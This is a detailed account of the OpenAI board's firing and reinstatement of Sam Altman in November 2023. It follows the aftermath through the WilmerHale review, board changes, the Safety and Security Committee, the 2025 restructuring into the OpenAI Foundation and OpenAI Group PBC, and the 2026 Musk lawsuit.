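### Sunday: Murati and Shear

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board had made her interim chief executive, which gave her the power to hire, and she used it to rehire Altman. But the directors could replace her, and they began looking for someone else.

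Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted it and promised to investigate how the board had come to fire Altman.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, as Field reported. Altman asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She told him that the directors did not want him in their meeting, that they had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you", and that they wanted a new chief executive that night. When he asked who it was, she wrote "rando twitch guy". (Field puts this part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning.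 GeekWire has Shear in the job by Sunday, so the time may come from a different time zone.)

Murati also wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Hao reported that Sutskever told the independent directors something very similar before the firing. The message is Murati's summary, written to Altman in the middle of the night, but it suggests that the directors raised concerns about AGI with her in private, though their public statements did not mention them.

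On Sunday 19 November, Murati refused to put her name to the statement in which the board stood by its decision. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. Toner thought only Murati could have done that, because her complaints had helped persuade the directors to fire Altman. She said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind", and called her "remarkably passive".

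The texts show Murati taking an active role, rehiring Altman, passing him news from the board and asking Nadella for help. Toner has better evidence for her claim that Murati did not tell her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. But the directors' plan depended on Murati's support, and they had neither secured it beforehand nor told her their reasons.

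Murati has defended herself by saying that OpenAI could have collapsed. In testimony, she criticized the board's decision and said that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", The Verge (2026) reported. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that the company would have "imploded", but reports differ on what she thought had saved it. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* says it was her own involvement, while Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) says it was Altman's return.

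Murati was probably right about the risk. But much of it came from a walkout that she threatened to join, so it is weak evidence that the directors were wrong about Altman. She could think Altman a bad manager and still not want the company to collapse, and she said under oath that she stood by her criticisms of him.

Late on Sunday, after Shear's appointment, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. He wrote in the same post, "We remain committed to our partnership with OpenAI" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). Microsoft would therefore be working with the staff whether they stayed at OpenAI or joined Microsoft.

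### Monday: the employees' letter

On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the two men got their jobs back. They wrote that the board's actions had "undermined our mission and company", and objected that it had replaced Murati, who was the first to sign the letter, "against the best interests of the company".

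Hundreds signed the employee letter within hours. One tally later reached 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, and Field gives a final figure of more than 750.

The 97% signature rate is a poor measure of whether the staff thought Altman was honest, because they had several other reasons to sign and most had never seen the evidence. Toner said on The TED AI Show that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was not on the staff and had reason to play down their verdict on her, but the fear was plausible. Support was very public, with hundreds of employees posting hearts online for Altman's return, and anyone who held out might soon be working for him. Employees also had money, loyalty and a wish to keep working with the same people as reasons to sign.

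Three days after helping to fire Altman, Sutskever also signed the demand that the whole board, including himself, resign. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". In his deposition he denied having worried about losing his equity. He did not withdraw the accusations in his memo.

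Murati took his signature as a turning point. Early that morning she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and gave "Ilya signed our petition" as the reason. Later she asked Nadella for a public statement of support, because "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" was now a priority for her. (Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Musk had started his own AI company, xAI.)

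Sutskever's change of mind did not give Altman a majority on the four-member board, because the three independent directors could still outvote Sutskever. If D'Angelo had also changed sides, the board would have been deadlocked at two against two. The directors held out for another day and a half, which fits Murati's remark to Altman, before the letter went out, that it "wouldn't matter".

### Tuesday: choosing a new board

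By Tuesday morning Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and Altman told Nadella and Scott that a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". He then asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible members.

An unredacted version of their texts became public when Nadella testified. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, GeekWire reported. Nadella pointed out that Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive, had been on Amazon's board. He acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following year. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure "that OpenAI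 doesn't blow up".

Musk's lawyers said the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. GeekWire called Microsoft's influence "closer to a shadow veto". The phrase fits Greene and Gordon, who did not get seats, but not Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Summers joined the board even though Smith had warned that he was "so mercurial" and "too risky", since he would be deciding Altman's future.

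That evening Altman gave Microsoft the final list of directors: Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Investors had included Taylor on a list they drew up over the weekend. GeekWire describes the three-man board as Altman's proposal, but his texts read more as if he was passing on terms he had been offered. He wrote that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", and then: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

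OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was Wednesday in New York. The directors voted to reinstate Altman, and Sutskever voted in favour.

| | Before the firing | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Returned to the company, no board seat |
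| Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Left the board, remained an employee until May 2024 |
| Toner and McCauley | Directors | Left the board |
| D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Taylor | No role | Chairman of the board |
| Summers | No role | Director |

The directors reversed the firing and gave up three of their four seats. In return, they kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, at least initially, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. This was a concession, since Bloomberg had reported over the weekend that he would return only if the board cleared him of wrongdoing. He had also wanted everyone who voted against him to leave, but D'Angelo stayed.

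Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were an interim board, and their first job was to appoint a larger one. Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats on it, according to sources cited by Fortune (2023), although Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat. Heeter and Clark reported that the employees' share sale was going ahead again as soon as Altman returned, and they expected it to close in December.

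D'Angelo's part in the bargaining is the least documented. On Sunday, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". So D'Angelo was already looking for a compromise while the board was hiring Shear, two days before the deal. Because he kept his seat, the interim board included someone who had received the Sutskever memos and voted to fire Altman.

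## The inquiry, the new board and the dispute over what happened, 2023 to 2026

### The WilmerHale review

Altman had accepted an investigation of his conduct as part of the deal that brought him back. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Taylor and Summers, who had played no part in the firing, chaired the committee. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings.

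WilmerHale attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman. It also concluded that the announcement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described the directors' reasons. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors.

The lawyers found that the board had not fired Altman over worries about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's research, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. This finding is further evidence against the Q* story. It is harder to reconcile with the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo and the GPT-4 approvals, unless the directors objected to false reports about safety reviews and not to the models themselves.

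WilmerHale criticised how the directors had fired Altman. They had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had nevertheless found that the old board acted in good faith.

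The inquiry's best-known conclusion is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a weaker defence of Altman than it may sound, because a board that can dismiss an officer with or without cause is hardly ever obliged to do so, and conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it. The finding is compatible both with most of the accusations against him and with the view that the directors overreacted. OpenAI published it alongside a statement of "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman.

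OpenAI has never published a full report. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only briefings, findings and a summary. WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times, and the committee then made a recommendation to the full board, but it is unclear how much the other directors learned. Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, but a unanimous vote means less if some directors had heard only the committee's account.

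Toner and McCauley did not accept that the review had settled the matter. In a joint statement that March, they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### The new directors

Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, and three new directors joined with him. Brockman returned only as an executive. More appointments followed, and by the end of 2026 D'Angelo was the only director left from the four who had fired Altman.

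| Director | Background | Joined | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | April 2018 | Serving |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Chairman |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | November 2023 | Resigned November 2025 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Serving |
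| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Serving |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Serving |
| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of Instacart | March 2024 | Left in 2025 for an executive job at OpenAI |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general, cybersecurity expert | June 2024 | Serving |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | August 2024 | Serving on the nonprofit board only |
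| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Serving |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | By September 2026 | Serving |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | By September 2026 | Serving |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | Serving on the nonprofit board only |

Summers left the board after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He said he was "deeply ashamed" of staying in touch with Epstein, according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). Of the directors who chaired the special committee, only Taylor is still on the board.

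From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he later advised the US government on AI safety. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In 2023, critics of the firing faulted Toner and McCauley for their links to people with similar fears. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

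Sutskever largely stayed away from OpenAI's offices after the crisis and left the company in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led safety research with him, left the same month and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Later that month the board created a Safety and Security Committee, whose four members included Altman. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's role could attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms.

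OpenAI changed the arrangement in September 2024, on the committee's own recommendation. Peters reported that Kolter became chair of an independent committee with the authority to delay a model's launch, and that neither Altman nor Taylor was a member. The committee can now require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model, or stop the release altogether, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

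The 2023 board had full authority over releases too, but its members complained that they did not know enough to use it. The new committee has a clearer job, and the company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. However, this means the committee still depends on those leaders for much of what it knows. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that part-time directors cannot effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts.

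### Regulators

The directors' view that Altman had not been candid with them raised the possibility that investors had been misinformed too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had sought internal communications and was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. No charges against OpenAI have been made public. WilmerHale found that statements to investors had not prompted the firing. That helps OpenAI, but the finding concerns the directors' motives rather than the accuracy of the statements.

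Soon after Altman's return, Microsoft received an observer seat on the nonprofit board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. By then, competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

In December 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began to consider whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, partly because Microsoft seemed to have helped bring Altman back. In March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it judged that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since acquired control. That reasonably describes November 2023, when Microsoft could make the directors' position very difficult but could not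 replace them.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's deal with OpenAI alongside similar deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could give the cloud companies rights of consultation and control and make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. The study did not lead to an order against Microsoft or OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI could govern itself

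In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board believing that OpenAI's unusual structure might let it govern itself. They concluded from the firing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments had to regulate AI companies. They warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones, so policymakers should act independently of the leading AI firms. They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

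Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the account of events at OpenAI, citing WilmerHale's review and noting that both women had contributed to it. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They were well placed to judge his behaviour in those months, but it is weak evidence of how he had treated the earlier board, because for much of that time they were overseeing an investigation into him.

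The exchange did not settle whether the structure could have worked if the 2023 board had made fewer mistakes. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves to the staff and secured Murati's support. But much of the pressure would have remained, because employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft would still have had a reason to offer them jobs. A better explanation could have reduced the number of people who wanted to leave, though perhaps not enough to save the decision.

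Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that even inventive forms of corporate governance would struggle to restrain the profit motive. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing was an obvious attempt to do so, but the directors reversed it within five days, which supports Weissman's main point.

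Toner has continued to argue for outside oversight. In September 2024 she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the leading companies treated building AGI as a serious goal, and that the public did not appreciate this. She recommended transparency requirements, independent audits and whistleblower protections. In 2025 she became interim executive director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

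### The restructuring of October 2025

The firing showed investors that a small board with no financial stake could remove the person they were backing. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says the episode "kicked off the company's effort to restructure". Another cause was that OpenAI needed far more capital than it had in 2023, and a conventional company with ordinary shares can raise money more easily than one with capped profits. Investors in its October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

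In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with only a minority shareholder's rights over the business, so its board could no longer have fired Altman.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general then negotiated conditions for not objecting to the new structure, which took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

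| | Nonprofit board in 2023 | OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the chief executive | Could do so directly | Can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, who oversee the chief executive |
| Shareholders' power over directors | None | Two-thirds of shareholders can remove OpenAI Group directors, but no more than a third of them in any 12 months |
| When the mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In decisions on safety and security |
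| Releasing models | Full control | Its safety committee can require changes or stop a release |
| AGI | Board decided when OpenAI had reached it, and Microsoft's licence ended there | No special rights |
| Share of the business | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

The Foundation's new stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. The warrant gives it additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could tempt the charity to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Even so, these critics of the restructuring called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal.

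Shareholders would find it difficult to use their new power against the Foundation's wishes. A removal needs the support of two-thirds of all shares. The other shareholders held 74% at closing, so holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to back it. Microsoft held roughly 27%, so no such vote could have succeeded without its support.

The Foundation's power is harder to assess because most of its directors also sit on the board they are supposed to control. All of its October 2025 directors except Kolter joined OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this was "to avoid fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors put the company first, the charity's right to replace them would be practically meaningless.

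The attorneys general tried to limit the overlap. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

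California worded its condition differently. Its memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) calls for at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, when the parties signed the memorandum, Christiano does not meet the condition. OpenAI had described the change as a Foundation director moving off the company's board.

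Whether directors could fire Altman again would depend on how the votes were split between the two boards. Going by the announced appointments, the Foundation has eleven directors, and all of them except Kolter and Christiano also vote at OpenAI Group. If both boards decide by simple majority, six Foundation directors including those two would control the Foundation but have only four of the nine votes at OpenAI Group. To dismiss Altman, they would first have to replace some of OpenAI Group's directors. The rules may be stricter, since Schizer described the simple-majority rule only up to October 2025 in his analysis for the court.

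The reasons for a dismissal would also matter more now than they did in 2023. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, but not on other matters. WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 firing was about trust, not safety. A similar firing today could therefore fall outside the rule on safety and security, and the company's directors would then have to consider what it might cost investors. The Foundation's directors would still owe their duty to the mission.

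Some of the conditions address the old board's lack of information. Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and must receive whatever its directors receive. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint the company's directors. These rules bring in outsiders who don't own shares in the company or work there. But Kolter's rights cover only what reaches the company's board, and the directors in 2023 complained that Altman had given them incomplete or false information.

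The conditions also do not address what defeated the 2023 board. OpenAI's employees can still leave, and a competitor can still offer to hire them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity he had helped fund into a commercial business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. The firing was not one of his legal claims. By then, Luca Guadagnino had filmed a drama about it, *Artificial*, with Andrew Garfield as Altman.

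Musk's lawyers used the events of November 2023 as evidence on both points. The former directors' testimony cast doubt on Altman's honesty, and the texts with Nadella suggested that a commercial partner had helped choose the charity's board. This supported the argument of Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, that OpenAI had reduced the nonprofit to a shell. He compared it to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported.

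OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported the creation of a for-profit arm and was trying to damage a competitor to xAI. They also argued that his $38 million in donations came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. And they pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, by then worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

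On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the finding at once and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

The time limit for suing was three years. Musk sued in 2024, and the jury found that he had by then known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years. The evidence about the firing and Microsoft's $10 billion investment therefore did not affect the outcome. Both took place in 2023, within the time limit, but Musk's claims were about a change he had known about years earlier.

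The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Altman had enriched himself, and the form did not ask them whether he had lied to the board in 2023. Both sides have overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer said it showed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

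Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. The verdict against him came while the judge was holding a hearing on those remedies.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the date Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. If he won, the appeals court would most likely revive his claims without deciding them, and another court would still have to hear the evidence about the charity.
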